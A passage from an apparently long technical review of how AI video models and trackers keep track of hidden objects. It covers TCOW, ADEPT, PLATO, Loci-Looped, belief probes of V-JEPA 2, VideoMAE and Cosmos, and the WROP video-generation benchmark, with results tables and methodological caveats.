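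Tokmakov and colleagues describe this as self-supervised learning in which object permanence emerges. That is accurate for the frames where the object is hidden, but the training data still labels each object before and after it is hidden, and identifies it as the same object. Like the 1997 network, and unlike the chicks in the first rearing experiment, this network learns from objects reappearing.

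### TCOW and real containers

*Tracking through Containers and Occluders in the Wild* (Van Hoorick, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark and a model, both called TCOW. The model is a transformer that receives a video and an outline of one object in the first frame. In every later frame, it outlines the object, including any hidden parts, along with anything in front of it or containing it. Outlining the container is useful when nobody could tell exactly where the object is inside it.

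The researchers trained the model on 3,600 simulated scenes of 36 frames each, with 6 to 36 objects falling and colliding at random. They added containers so that objects would often land inside them. They then tested the model on new simulated scenes and, without further training, on 79 real videos. The table shows overlap scores. The target scores include frames in which the target is visible.

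| Test videos | Target | Occluder | Container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenes | 53.0 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Real office scenes | 69.4 | 30.1 | 11.7 |
| Real cup games | 38.3 | 35.0 | 7.6 |
| Real videos from public collections | 52.8 | 33.4 | – |

In the simulated frames where another object completely hid the target, TCOW's target score was only 16.6. A rule that continued the target's last movement in a straight line scored 15.6, although it was given perfect information about the target until it disappeared. TCOW was much better at identifying what hid an object than at locating the hidden object.

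Van Hoorick and colleagues also trained a version using only the visible parts of objects. It scored 0.1 for fully hidden targets but 64.6 for occluders and 60.0 for containers in the simulated scenes. On real video, it did about as well as the full version, and it was better at finding occluders in the office scenes. Its training labels still identified the object hiding the target, so the comparison shows the value of outlining hidden parts but doesn't test the value of telling the network where to look for a hidden object.

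### ADEPT: known physics and uncertain objects

Other researchers built permanence into the representation itself by giving each object a slot, a part of the system's state reserved for that object.

Smith, Mei and colleagues introduced ADEPT in 2019 in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*. ADEPT describes each object separately and uses a conventional physics engine, the kind of program that moves objects in video games. Its neural networks were trained to divide an image into objects and estimate each one's size, location, velocity and rotation. ADEPT reduces every shape to either a thin block, which usually represents a screen, or an ellipsoid. This discards detail but helps it handle unfamiliar objects.

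ADEPT then maintains many complete guesses about the scene, called particles, which together represent its belief state. The physics engine moves each particle forward in a slightly different way. ADEPT gives more weight to particles that match the next image and replaces poor matches with copies of better ones. A particle that includes a ball loses no weight while a screen hides the ball.

The physics engine alone would make a disappearance practically impossible, so if a ball did vanish, ADEPT could have no particle that matched the scene. Smith and colleagues therefore gave objects a very small chance of appearing, disappearing or changing velocity without a cause. This is equivalent to setting the survival probability in a Bayes filter just below 1. ADEPT measures surprise as −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to what it observed. With natural logarithms, surprise is about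 0.1 for an event with a probability of 0.9 and about 6.9 for one with a probability of 0.001.

The researchers tested ADEPT on eight scenarios adapted from infant experiments, including the rotating screen. Its training videos did not contain these scenarios or the objects used in them. ADEPT distinguished impossible from possible events better than chance in all eight, and about as accurately as adults. None of the comparison networks, which had no separate object representations, did better than chance in all eight. ADEPT learned to find objects in images, but its designers supplied the rules for what happens to them afterwards, including the rule that they persist.

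### PLATO: learned physics and supplied outlines

PLATO, from 2022, has built-in object slots but learns how objects behave. For each frame, it receives an image and the true outline of every visible object. One network compresses each object into a code of 16 numbers. A recurrent network with a separate memory for each object then predicts the codes for the next frame from these codes and the interactions between objects. PLATO learned from simulated physical events that did not include the test events.

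The researchers compared PLATO with two networks that described the whole scene with a single code. One used 16 numbers, as many as PLATO uses for one object. The other used 128, as many as PLATO uses for eight, and had about four million more weights than PLATO in its prediction module. PLATO's prediction error was larger for impossible events than for possible ones on all five physical principles tested, including the persistence of hidden objects. Even the larger comparison network did better than chance on only two, so PLATO's advantage did not come from greater capacity. The equivalent of 28 hours of video was enough to train PLATO.

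PLATO was also given object outlines, which the comparison networks lacked. The outlines separated the objects and, because they came in a consistent order, showed which object was which from frame to frame. As Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, this bypasses part of the problem of learning object permanence. The comparison shows that slots and supplied outlines help together, but not how much slots would help alone. V-JEPA's later success on short scenes shows that a network can pass some permanence tests without either.

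### Loci-Looped: ignoring an empty view

Traub and colleagues designed Loci-Looped to find the objects for itself. It has several slots, each of which can describe an object's appearance and position. The network learns to use them by predicting the next frame, without object labels or outlines, although it receives a picture of the empty background. In every frame, it combines what it currently observes with what it predicted:

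slot = α × observed + (1 − α) × predicted

For each object, the network chooses one α for appearance and another for position. When α is 1, it relies entirely on the image, and when α is 0, entirely on its own prediction. Being able to set α to exactly 0 matters when an object is hidden, because any higher value would make the record fade a little in every frame, as a belief does when its survival probability is 0.99.

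The training objective also penalises the network for using observations, so it learns to rely on its predictions much of the time, even when an object is visible. This gives it practice at following hidden objects. Another part of the objective discourages changes in an object's appearance and position.

Traub and colleagues trained Loci-Looped on ADEPT's 1,000 training videos, in which up to seven objects cross the scene at constant speed and sometimes hide one another. They tested it on 35 videos in which one or two objects passed behind a large screen. The table shows the percentage of slots that were still following their object accurately when it left the scene.

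| System | Successful tracking |
|---|---|
| Loci-Looped | 96.6% |
| Loci-Looped with α set by how much of the object is visible | 43.6% |
| Loci-Looped without direct reuse of predictions | 7.4% |
| Its predecessor, Loci-v1 | 38.4% |
| SAVi, another system with slots | 3.2% |

The version that scored 7.4% still had slots, so reserving a place for each object was not enough. The network also needed a way to carry a slot's contents forward without replacing them with an observation of the screen. Loci-Looped did not need the extra training penalty that its predecessor had, which was designed to preserve hidden objects.

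Loci-Looped's measured surprise was also higher when one of the objects failed to emerge from behind the screen (p = 0.047) and when the screen fell and revealed nothing there (p < 0.001). Before the screen fell, the model tended to keep placing the missing object behind it, although its training videos never showed an object disappearing permanently. The surprise measurements include only slots that had followed their objects successfully.

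### Which kind of help mattered

The seven systems use different combinations of labels, training data and design.

| System | Labels for hidden objects | Training videos | Place for each object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPNet | yes | simulated, with frequent containment | yes |
| PermaTrack | yes | simulated and real streets | no, one map of the scene |
| Random-walk successor | no, only before and after hiding | LA-CATER or streets | no, one map of the scene |
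| TCOW | yes | simulated, with added containers | no, one target at a time |
| ADEPT | no | simulated, with some occlusion | yes, with known physics |
| PLATO | no, but true outlines of visible objects | simulated physical events | yes |
| Loci-Looped | no | ADEPT's videos | yes |

Labels for hidden positions helped PermaTrack but made no useful difference to its successor. Such labels seem to be one way to get a network to connect the moments before and after an object is hidden, and the random-walk objective does this without them. The evidence for object slots is harder to interpret, because PLATO did much better than networks without slots but was also given the objects' outlines. Loci-Looped did well without outlines, but only with its direct route for predictions.

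None of these comparisons includes a network trained on matched videos in which nothing is hidden, so they don't show whether a network needs to see objects being hidden during training.

### Learning one dataset's hiding patterns

Gary Marcus objected that the early networks may learn only the patterns of their training events, and his objection applies to these systems too. LA-CATER, for instance, uses cones as the covers, so a network trained on it could learn to follow a cone that has come down over the sphere and still fail when someone puts a ball into a bag. High scores on new videos from the same generator would not expose this weakness.

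TCOW provides some evidence for this concern. Its container score fell from 71.6 in simulated scenes to 11.7 or less on real video. It did not satisfactorily handle any real video in which one container went inside another, and it had great difficulty when people shuffled identical cups. It also failed with transparent containers, probably because its training scenes had none. Some of the drop may come from the change in appearance. When Van Hoorick and colleagues trained the model on the same scenes with flat colours instead of realistic surfaces, its target score on the real office videos fell from 69.4 to 35.7.

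ADEPT and PLATO transferred better. ADEPT's tests used objects and events absent from its training, and PLATO still distinguished possible from impossible events on other researchers' test set. Those tests were also simulated, though, and PLATO's success depended on accurate outlines. Traub and colleagues had not yet applied Loci-Looped to real scenes. They also note that it predicts only one possible future, which is a problem when an object could change direction while hidden.

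PermaTrack offers the strongest evidence of transfer to real video, because it was trained without labels for hidden objects in real video. After training only on simulated streets, it scored 83.3 for cars on KITTI, compared with 73.8 for the published version of CenterTrack, but it was slightly worse than CenterTrack at tracking people. Further training on KITTI alone reduced the score for cars to 75.7, which Tokmakov and colleagues attribute to the network unlearning how to track hidden objects. Training on simulated and real video together raised the scores to 84.7 for cars and 56.3 for people.

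## What a general video model keeps of a hidden object, measured from inside

Unlike the trackers, V-JEPA and similar general video models do not output a position for a hidden object, and they can pass a surprise test without keeping any record of the object. So researchers have to examine these models' internal activity to find out what they keep while an object is out of sight.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, measured what V-JEPA 2 keeps of a hidden object. They first used films of magic tricks in which viewers had rated the moments of surprise. The model's prediction error identified those moments no better than the amount of movement in the picture did. This could mean that the model made no prediction about the hidden object, or that the error failed to reveal one. They therefore built a test that directly measures what the model predicts for the hidden region.

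### How the probe works

A probe measures what a network's internal activity encodes. It can be a simple classifier trained on that activity, or a comparison with the activity that known scenes produce. Xie and Alanwar mainly used a comparison, which they call a belief probe.

Like V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 has an encoder that describes video and a predictor that fills in missing parts of the description. Xie and Alanwar left the weights of both unchanged. They drew simple scenes in which a ball moves in a straight line at constant speed, and made two versions of each. At a chosen frame, the ball continues in one version and vanishes in the other. The versions are identical before that frame, and afterwards they differ only in a band along the ball's path. The test has four steps:

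1. Remove the band from the encoder's input from the chosen frame onwards, which makes the input the same for both versions.
2. Let the predictor fill in the description of the missing band.
3. Run the encoder on both complete versions to get the correct descriptions of the band with the ball and without it.
4. At the place where the ball should be, check which of the two descriptions the prediction is closer to.

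The test produces a separate result for every two frames, or 0.27 seconds of video. Each result is the share of 60 scenes in which the prediction was closer to the version with the ball, not a probability that the model assigns. A result near 50% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

The ball in these scenes is hidden by a band missing from the input, much as blocks of video were missing during training, rather than by an object in front of it. A drawn screen would not work, because the correct description of that area would then be of the screen, not the ball.

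A signed distance shows how close each decision was:

e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖

Here ẑ is the predictor's description of the place where the ball should be, and the two z's are the encoder's descriptions of the same place without and with the ball. The bars again mean absolute difference. e is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the description with the ball, and −1 if it exactly matches the one without. Suppose the prediction is 2.00 away from the description without the ball and 2.06 away from the one with it, and the two descriptions are 2 apart. Then e = −0.03, and the ball counts as absent although the prediction is almost equally far from both.

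A predictor with no memory would probably fill the gap with background, which is closer to the version without a ball, so it would score near zero rather than 50%. To measure that score, Xie and Alanwar ran a control in which they removed the same band but never drew a ball. In another control, the ball left the frame at the moment the band went missing. A model that remembered only that the scene had recently contained a ball would respond the same way to this control as to a hidden ball. Xie and Alanwar also scored a copy of the last view, meaning the encoder's description of the same patches from just before the band went missing, to show what a model would achieve by freezing the picture.

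### The ball drops out of the prediction

The table shows how often ViT-H, the middle of V-JEPA 2's three sizes, gave a prediction closer to the version with the ball.

| Seconds since the ball was last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Control: no ball drawn | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Control: ball left the frame | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
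| Copy of the last view | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% | 8% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
| Control: no ball drawn | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 2% |
| Copy of the last view | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The moving ball disappeared from the prediction after one step. The other two model sizes did no better, and the size of the ball made no difference. Xie and Alanwar added a third version of each scene, in which the ball stopped where it was last seen. From 0.8 seconds on, the prediction was closest to the version without a ball in 60% to 97% of scenes, so the model had not simply misjudged how far the ball had rolled.

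A stationary ball should be easier, since a system only has to leave its record unchanged. From 0.53 seconds on, ViT-H's prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 41% of scenes on average, against at most 7% in the control. The smaller and larger models averaged 16% and 13%. Copying the last view averaged at least 97%, much better than all three models. The copy also did well on the moving ball for about a second, presumably because the ball moves only 24 pixels per second in a 256-pixel image.

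The predictor seems to fill the hidden region from what surrounds it at the same moment. In one experiment, Xie and Alanwar left the band visible in the last four frames and showed the ball there. A ball seen before and after it was hidden was very probably there in between, but showing it again only raised the last hidden step from 0% to 15% and left the earlier ones about the same.

This habit could come from the model's training. V-JEPA's training removes the same blocks from every frame of a clip and hides about 90% of the picture, whereas the probe removes one narrow band partway through. Xie and Alanwar therefore tried a test closer to training. They hid a block in every frame and let the ball roll into it after 2.1 seconds in view. ViT-H scored 52% one step after the ball went in and 30% or less after that. When they also hid 90% of the remaining picture, apart from the ball's approach,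 ViT-H kept the ball in at least 87% of scenes until 1.1 seconds after it went in. The control fell to 2% after the first step. The smaller and larger models still lost the ball at once.

ViT-H can therefore use the past when it can see little of the present. This may help explain how a model that fails the main test can score well on IntPhys. In a surprise test like IntPhys, the predictor has to predict whole future frames, so it can't rely on surroundings from the same moment. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

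### A weak trace remains

The sudden fall from 92% to 0% reflects a small change in the prediction. ViT-H's average e went from +0.014 to −0.030, just enough to move almost every scene across the midpoint. In the control with no ball, e was −0.094 at the same moment. e still differed between the hidden-ball scenes and the control at every step up to 3.47 seconds (p < 10⁻¹⁸ in each), so the prediction still depended on the ball.

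Prediction errors unrelated to the ball push e towards zero, so Xie and Alanwar also measured how far the prediction lies along the line from one description to the other:

α = (ẑ − z_absent) · (z_present − z_absent) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖²

The dot multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. An α of 0 matches the version without the ball, and an α of 1 matches the version with it. For a moving ball, α was 0.43 after about half a second and 0.33 after 2.93 seconds. It was about 0.14 when there had never been a ball, and between 0.15 and 0.19 when the ball had left the frame. The trace is therefore specific to where the ball should be, and it fades slowly.

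Whether this counts as object permanence depends on what the trace has to do. Xie and Alanwar give priority to the decision because that is what another system using the prediction would receive. But a trace can be too weak for one response and strong enough for another, as Munakata and colleagues proposed for reaching and looking in infants.

### The encoder and the predictor

A classifier trained on the encoder's descriptions detected a visible ball with 100% accuracy, even when the ball's radius was only four pixels, so poor vision does not explain the predictor's failure. This test does not measure memory of a hidden ball.

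The test with a box is more relevant. An opaque box closed over the ball and then either moved along the row or stayed put. A classifier given only the encoder's representation of the closed box could tell whether it held a ball with 91% to 100% accuracy for the remaining 3.5 seconds of the clip. Xie and Alanwar then had the box open after a delay and used the predictor to fill in the box's interior. For a moving box, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 5% of scenes after half a second and in none after two seconds. For a stationary box, this share never exceeded 17%.

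They checked that this gap did not come from reading the two parts of the model in different ways. They applied a classifier trained on the encoder's descriptions to the predictor's output, and it found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later. But a new classifier trained on the predictor's output distinguished the scenes with a ball from the controls almost perfectly. The output therefore contains information about what happened earlier, but not in the form the encoder uses to represent a ball in that place.

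The encoder processes all 32 frames of a clip together, so its representation of the box in the last frame can draw directly on the frame in which the ball went in. Its success therefore doesn't show that it would retain information about the ball once those early frames were no longer in the input.

If the encoder holds the information but the predictor makes little use of it, easier access might help. *HERA* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added a small memory to V-JEPA 2 without changing the original weights. The memory stores patch descriptions from the beginning, middle and end of the context, and three million new weights are trained to retrieve them and pass them to the predictor. Accuracy on IntPhys 2 rose from 52.57% to 54.35%, or nine more pairs out of 506. Some groups of scenes improved more. On fixed-camera videos in which an object changes appearance, for example, accuracy rose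 from 46% to 63%. But those groups are small, and Yuan and colleagues chose the best context length for each one. Giving the predictor access to stored evidence was evidently not enough to solve the benchmark.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) also supports the finding about the encoder. It reports that features from V-JEPA 2's encoder, used without retraining, hold up better under occlusion than two video models whose weights were all retrained. The encoder has more trouble with real hands. Xie and Alanwar added a drawn coin to footage of an open palm and tested whether a classifier could detect it from the encoder's representation of the hand. Its accuracy was 75% to 89% while the hand was open and 56% to 59% after it closed, where guessing gives 50%.

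### The same test on VideoMAE and Cosmos

VideoMAE learns by reconstructing missing pixels, so Xie and Alanwar compared its reconstruction of the band with the actual pixels of each version. The test was flawed at first because VideoMAE's training adjusts every patch to a standard brightness and contrast, which makes a plain patch of ball look much like any other plain patch. With a plain ball, the control scored between 73% and 100% over the first six steps, although the model had never been shown a ball. They fixed this by using a checkered ball. The larger VideoMAE model then reconstructed the biggest ball for only 0.3 seconds, and the smaller models did not reconstruct it for that long.

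Cosmos works through a video in order and assigns a probability to each compressed code that could come next. Xie and Alanwar compared the probability of the codes for an opening box with a ball inside and for the same box without one. Codes for a ball are harder to predict in general, so they subtracted the same comparison in a control scene:

memory = log(p_ball / p_empty) in the test scene − log(p_ball / p_empty) in the control

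A positive value means Cosmos gave the ball more weight because of what the test scene had shown. The table gives averages over 30 scenes.

| Box | Time hidden | Compared with a box that never held a ball | Compared with a ball that left the frame | Scenes with a positive value in the last comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 | 97% |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 | 87% |
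| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 | 53% |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 | 23% |

Cosmos retains an object that stays where it was hidden, but it does not represent an object as moving with its container. If Xie and Alanwar had used only the box that never held a ball as a control, Cosmos would appear to retain the ball in both the stationary and the moving box. The other control shows that, for a moving box, an earlier view of a ball only leads Cosmos to represent one somewhere in the scene. Xie and Alanwar ran the test at a lower resolution than Cosmos was trained on, and they have no explanation for the negative values.

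### What trained classifiers find in video networks

Several studies have instead trained classifiers on a network's internal activity to tell possible videos from impossible ones. Their results are more favourable than the belief probe's, partly because the task is easier.

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained a separate classifier on every layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder, using the original IntPhys videos. Accuracy was close to chance in the early layers. About a third of the way through, it rose sharply to between 85% and 95%, peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards the output. The pattern was the same for the videos testing permanence, shape and continuous movement. Accuracy rose similarly in the largest VideoMAEv2 encoder, but not reliably in the smaller ones.

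To check that the network depends on these layers, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between patches that were close together in time. The classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to 52%, but accuracy at recognising still images fell only from 34% to 30%. The layers therefore do something specific to video, though it may not be specific to physics, because the ability to detect shuffled frames appears at the same depth.

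They also looked for a separate value for each object's motion, like the ones a physics engine keeps. The activity that encodes the direction of motion and the activity that distinguishes possible from impossible videos overlapped no more than two random sets of features would. That counts against the idea that the network judges a disappearance by computing where the object should have gone and checking whether it is there.

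*The Invisible Hand of Physics*, by Esmati, Nath and colleagues, examines video diffusion models, which generate a video by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. To see how such a model represents an existing video, the researchers ran this process backwards, from the video to noise, and recorded the model's internal activity. On IntPhys and InfLevel, a classifier trained on this activity judged whether single videos were physically possible with 81% average accuracy for the model WAN, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. A classifier trained on the compressed video that the models receive as input scored 50%. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the models construct the physical signal themselves.

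The compressed video must already contain the necessary information, since the model computes its activity from that video. But whether the ending of an IntPhys permanence video is possible depends on its beginning, and a simple linear classifier cannot combine separate cues about the two. The result therefore shows that the model makes the answer easy to read, which is still an achievement for a network trained only to remove noise.

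A layer where the signal is easy to read is also not necessarily important to the model's output. When Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer of WAN at a time, damage to the early layers did most to make their classifier classify the generated video as impossible, even though it had read the signal best from much later layers. They caution that their measure of damage depends on the classifier and may share its biases.

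The choice of classifier can reverse a comparison between networks. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) counts a scene in IntPhys 2 as correct only if both possible videos rank above both impossible ones, which random scores would achieve one time in six. A linear classifier succeeded on 31% of scenes with VideoMAE and 48% with V-JEPA. A classifier with its own attention layers, which can compare different moments of the video, succeeded on 74% with VideoMAE and 65% with V-JEPA. VideoMAE had the highest score of the six models in this second test, although a VideoMAE model kept almost nothing of the ball in Xie and Alanwar's test. The stronger classifier may be partly responsible for relating the beginning of a video to its end.

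In all of these studies, the network receives the complete video, including the moment when the object returns or fails to. A successful classifier shows that the network's internal representation contains information about the mismatch. In the belief probe, the network doesn't see the outcome, so the object can appear in the prediction only if the predictor has retained information about it.

### Training the model to keep the object

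Xie and Alanwar then trained the models further to see what would make them keep a hidden object. The table gives the last time at which at least half of the predictions were closer to the version with a moving ball. It also gives the scores for a stationary ball and a ball in a moving box. ViT-L is the smallest of the three models.

| Model and further training | Moving ball kept until | Stationary ball after 1.07 s | Ball in a moving box after 0.53 s |
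|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, none | 0 s | 12% | – |
| ViT-L, ordinary video of hands and robots (two runs) | 1.3 s and 1.1 s | 28% and 37% | – |
| ViT-L, ordinary internet video | 1.6 s | 15% | – |
| ViT-L, hands and robots with mixed masks, plus some container scenes | 0.5 s | 100% | 100% |
| ViT-H, none | 0 s | 52% | 5% |
| ViT-H, ordinary video with partial masks | 1.1 s | 100% | 30% |
| ViT-H, container scenes | – | – | 100% |

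The runs on ordinary video are the most relevant to whether permanence can come from general training. They lasted 16,000 steps and used the same kind of mask as V-JEPA's original training, which hides a block throughout the clip. Nobody labelled hidden objects or selected clips in which things go out of sight, yet the model went from losing a moving ball at once to keeping it for more than a second. Latent prediction therefore does not inevitably cause the original failure. Xie and Alanwar do not know which change made the difference, because their training also differed from the original in clip length, the share of the picture hidden and other settings.

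The improvement was also uneven, because these models kept track of a moving ball but mostly lost a stationary one. An expectation that objects persist should cover both, so the models may have learned to continue a movement more than to expect an object to persist.

Partial masks had nearly the opposite effect. They hide a block from some moment until the end of the clip, so the model sees what was there before. After 20,000 training steps with mostly partial masks, ViT-H kept a stationary ball to the end of the test. It also kept a moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but from 0.8 seconds on it mostly predicted the ball where it had last been visible, because it had learned that hidden objects stay put.

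Neither kind of mask taught the models much about containers. Xie and Alanwar then trained ViT-H's predictor for 3,000 steps on drawn scenes in which a ball may enter a box that later opens, and had it fill in the box's interior after the opening. This is explicit training, because the data was built around hiding. At a delay of half a second, training raised the score for a ball in a moving box from 5% to 100%, and the score was also 100% at every longer delay they tested, up to 2.93 seconds. Both controls stayed at zero, so the model did not just predict a ball in every box.

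The same program drew the training and test scenes, which makes a perfect score less impressive, but the score was still 85% to 97% with backgrounds from natural video. A good belief state would persist without a view of the hidden area and still change when a view became available, but the model had become slow to stop predicting the ball. When the last frames showed that the band was empty, it still predicted the ball in at least 65% of scenes during the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. Given the same evidence, the predictor trained with partial masks dropped to 5% within 0.8 seconds.

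When trained on real hands, the model learned another shortcut, which was to expect a coin in any hand that had held one earlier. Xie and Alanwar used footage of hands that open, close and open again, with a drawn coin on the palm. They first trained only the predictor, on clips in which the coin was either in the hand when it closed or never shown. They then tested it on clips in which the coin was shown but removed before the hand closed. The model predicted a coin in all of these clips, and in 75% of the clips in which the coin was still in the hand.

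They eliminated the shortcut by including the clips with the coin removed, adding container scenes and training the encoder as well. On eight new clips, the model predicted the coin every time it was in the hand and never when it was absent or removed. It did nearly as well on four clips of two people not seen in training. These samples are very small, and only five of the twelve clips had a version with the coin removed. On 39 clips of magicians' hands, the model predicted the coin 56% of the time when it was there and about 40% of the time when it had been removed.

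*OccJEPA* (2026) takes a similar approach with a later model, V-JEPA 2.1. It fine-tunes the predictor to fill in missing patches and uses the result to outline the covered parts of an object whose visible parts are already known. Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2.1, which is also scored during training on its descriptions of visible patches.

### Why a higher IntPhys score is weak evidence

The container training also raised ViT-H's accuracy on the original IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether the model's new memory for hidden objects caused this gain, Xie and Alanwar trained new copies of ViT-H's predictor on scenes from the same drawing program without the container task. Objects moved normally in one set of scenes and stayed still in another. In a third, every object jumped to a random place in every frame, so no object persisted.

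The table compares IntPhys scores, calculated in two ways, with the results of the belief probe. Each of the three control rows gives the average IntPhys score of three training runs.

| Training scenes | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise over context lengths | Moving ball after 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% | 0–17% |
| Containers | 93.3% | 91.4% | – | 100% |
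| Normal motion | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% | 0–30% |
| No motion | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% | 0–30% |
| Objects jump in every frame | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% | 0–30% |

Training on scenes without motion raised the score as much as training on container scenes, although the resulting model lost a moving ball within about a second and did not remember what was in a box. Even training on jumping objects added 4.5 points, nearly half of the largest gain. Some of the improvement must come from getting used to the look of simple computer-drawn scenes. The ranking also depends on the scoring method. With two context frames, the model trained without motion beats the one trained on jumping objects by five points, but the two are about equal when scored by the lowest surprise across context lengths.

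The two measures differ most clearly for the model trained on real hands. It had learned to distinguish a coin in the hand from a coin that someone had removed, yet its two training runs scored 27% and 31% on IntPhys, well below chance. The container training made no difference on IntPhys 2, where scores were 51% to 54% before and after.

The IntPhys figures are in some doubt because Xie and Alanwar's version of the lowest-surprise method does not reproduce the scores that Garrido and colleagues published. With two context frames and before further training, the smallest V-JEPA 2 model scored only 61% and the largest only 54%. Xie and Alanwar cannot explain these low scores. The comparison between their own models is still informative because they scored them all the same way.

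The jumping objects also reveal a weakness in the belief probe. The model trained on them predicted a stationary hidden ball in at least 88% of scenes at every step, like the models trained on objects that persist. No ball had stayed in place during that training, although the background had. The model may have learned to copy whatever was last in a patch, which on these scenes gives the same result as expecting an object to remain. Separating the two would require scenes from a different drawing program or real video of objects going out of sight, and Xie and Alanwar have not yet run the two-version test on such video. They also have not tried the probe on a model with built-in memory, which would show how high a system that keeps track of hidden objects can score.

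## Hidden objects in generated video and interactive worlds

When a model generates video, researchers can watch its prediction instead of using the belief probe to read it from numbers inside the network. They show the model the first half of an event, such as a ball rolling into a tunnel, and have it generate the rest. Then they check whether the ball comes out in the right place and still looks like the same ball.

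This production test is harder than a surprise test because the model has to generate the ending itself. A surprise test might detect a trace of a hidden ball as weak as the one in V-JEPA 2's predictor, but a video generated from the same prediction would probably show no ball. In this respect, the production test resembles infant search tests more than looking tests.

A wrong ending is harder to interpret than a wrong surprise score. Generators start from random noise and can produce different endings, so one bad video doesn't show that the model always gets the ending wrong. The model may also keep track of the ball but draw it badly. A right ending can mislead too. These models usually receive a text prompt with the clip, and a ball may appear just because the prompt mentions one. The test needs only the finished video, though, so researchers can use it on commercial models whose internal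 activity they cannot inspect.

### The WROP exam

*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a production test called WROP. It uses 150 scene generators, programs that each use the 3D software Blender to draw many versions of one event. Sixty test solidity, for instance whether a ball stops at a hole too small for it. The other 90 test permanence and fall into three families.

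| Family | Generators | Event | Correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving behind a screen | 26 | An object passes behind a screen or through a tunnel | It comes out on the far side, with the same appearance and direction |
| Covered scene | 29 | A curtain, door or panel covers stationary objects and then moves away | The same objects are in the same places |
| Containers | 35 | A drawer, box or cup hides an object and may then move | The object is wherever its container ends up |

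A typical clip lasts five seconds. The model receives the first half and has to generate the second, in which the decisive event happens. Some scenes are designed so that simple rules fail. In one, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and open again, so a model that leaves each object at its old position gets the ending wrong.

Zhang and colleagues gave the exam, which contains 300 clips, two from each generator, to 14 models. Four of the models are continuation models, which generate the frames that follow the input. Three are reference-to-video models, which use the input as a visual guide and generate the whole event afresh. The other seven are editing models, which repaint the input frame by frame. Their output covers the same stretch of time as the input, so it cannot properly show what happens next. Half of the models were therefore poorly suited to the exam, regardless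 of what they retain about hidden objects.

Twenty people judged the results, because Zhang and colleagues consider vision-language models unreliable judges of physical events. A rater saw the input and the prompt, then chose between two anonymous videos or called them about equal. Zhang and colleagues converted these choices into ratings on the Elo scale, which is best known from chess. If R is a model's rating, then

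probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The table shows the ratings of eight models and their ranks among all 14 in each permanence family. Zhang and colleagues trained PWM-WROP on clips from WROP.

| Model | Type | Rating (95% interval) | Behind a screen | Covered scene | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | reference | 1724 (1629–1865) | 2 | 6 | 1 |
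| MiniMax H3 | reference | 1724 (1645–1838) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| PWM-WROP | continuation | 1680 (1604–1782) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Seedance 2.5 | reference | 1650 (1554–1752) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Runway Aleph 2 | editing | 1518 (1425–1622) | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok Imagine | continuation | 1457 (1363–1555) | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| LTX-2.3 Extend | continuation | 1453 (1364–1546) | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| MAGI-1 | continuation | 1248 (1137–1316) | 14 | 13 | 13 |

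The top four models are clearly ahead of the rest, but their order is uncertain because the ratings come from only 361 comparisons. Each model took part in 50 to 52 of them, so raters saw its answers to at most 52 of the 300 questions. The ranks within a family depend on about a dozen comparisons per model. Raters also had to consider how natural the movement looked and how well the video matched the prompt, so a video could win for reasons unrelated to permanence.

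A larger limitation is that the ratings are relative. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often each model brought the hidden object back correctly, so even the highest-rated models might fail on many of the scenes.

### Typical failures

Zhang and colleagues describe an example from each permanence family. In the first, three coloured balls roll into parallel tunnels. Gemini Omni Flash, an editing model, produced four balls at the exit and put them in the wrong lanes. In the second, a screen slides in front of a row of three objects. Seedance 2.5 drew an oversized screen over an empty part of the scene, while the original objects stayed partly visible beside it. When the screen moved away, three objects appeared where there had been nothing.

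The container example uses three identical cups on a turntable, with a ball under the front one. The turntable makes half a turn, which carries the ball to the back. Seedance 2.5 drew the rotation correctly, then lifted the cup that was now at the front and showed the ball there. The ball still existed in the video, but it hadn't moved with its cup.

PWM-WROP got the ending right in all these cases. Zhang and colleagues chose them from scenes that strongly affected the rankings, so these examples illustrate the kinds of error that occur but not how common each is.

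### Training on the exam's own scenes

Zhang and colleagues made PWM-WROP by further training Cosmos3-Nano, a video model from Nvidia, on 1.5 million WROP clips, 10,000 from each generator. The tuned model has 16 billion weights. It learned to generate the second half of each clip from the first half and the prompt, without labels for the positions of hidden objects. This is still explicit training in object permanence, because most of the clips were built around hiding objects.

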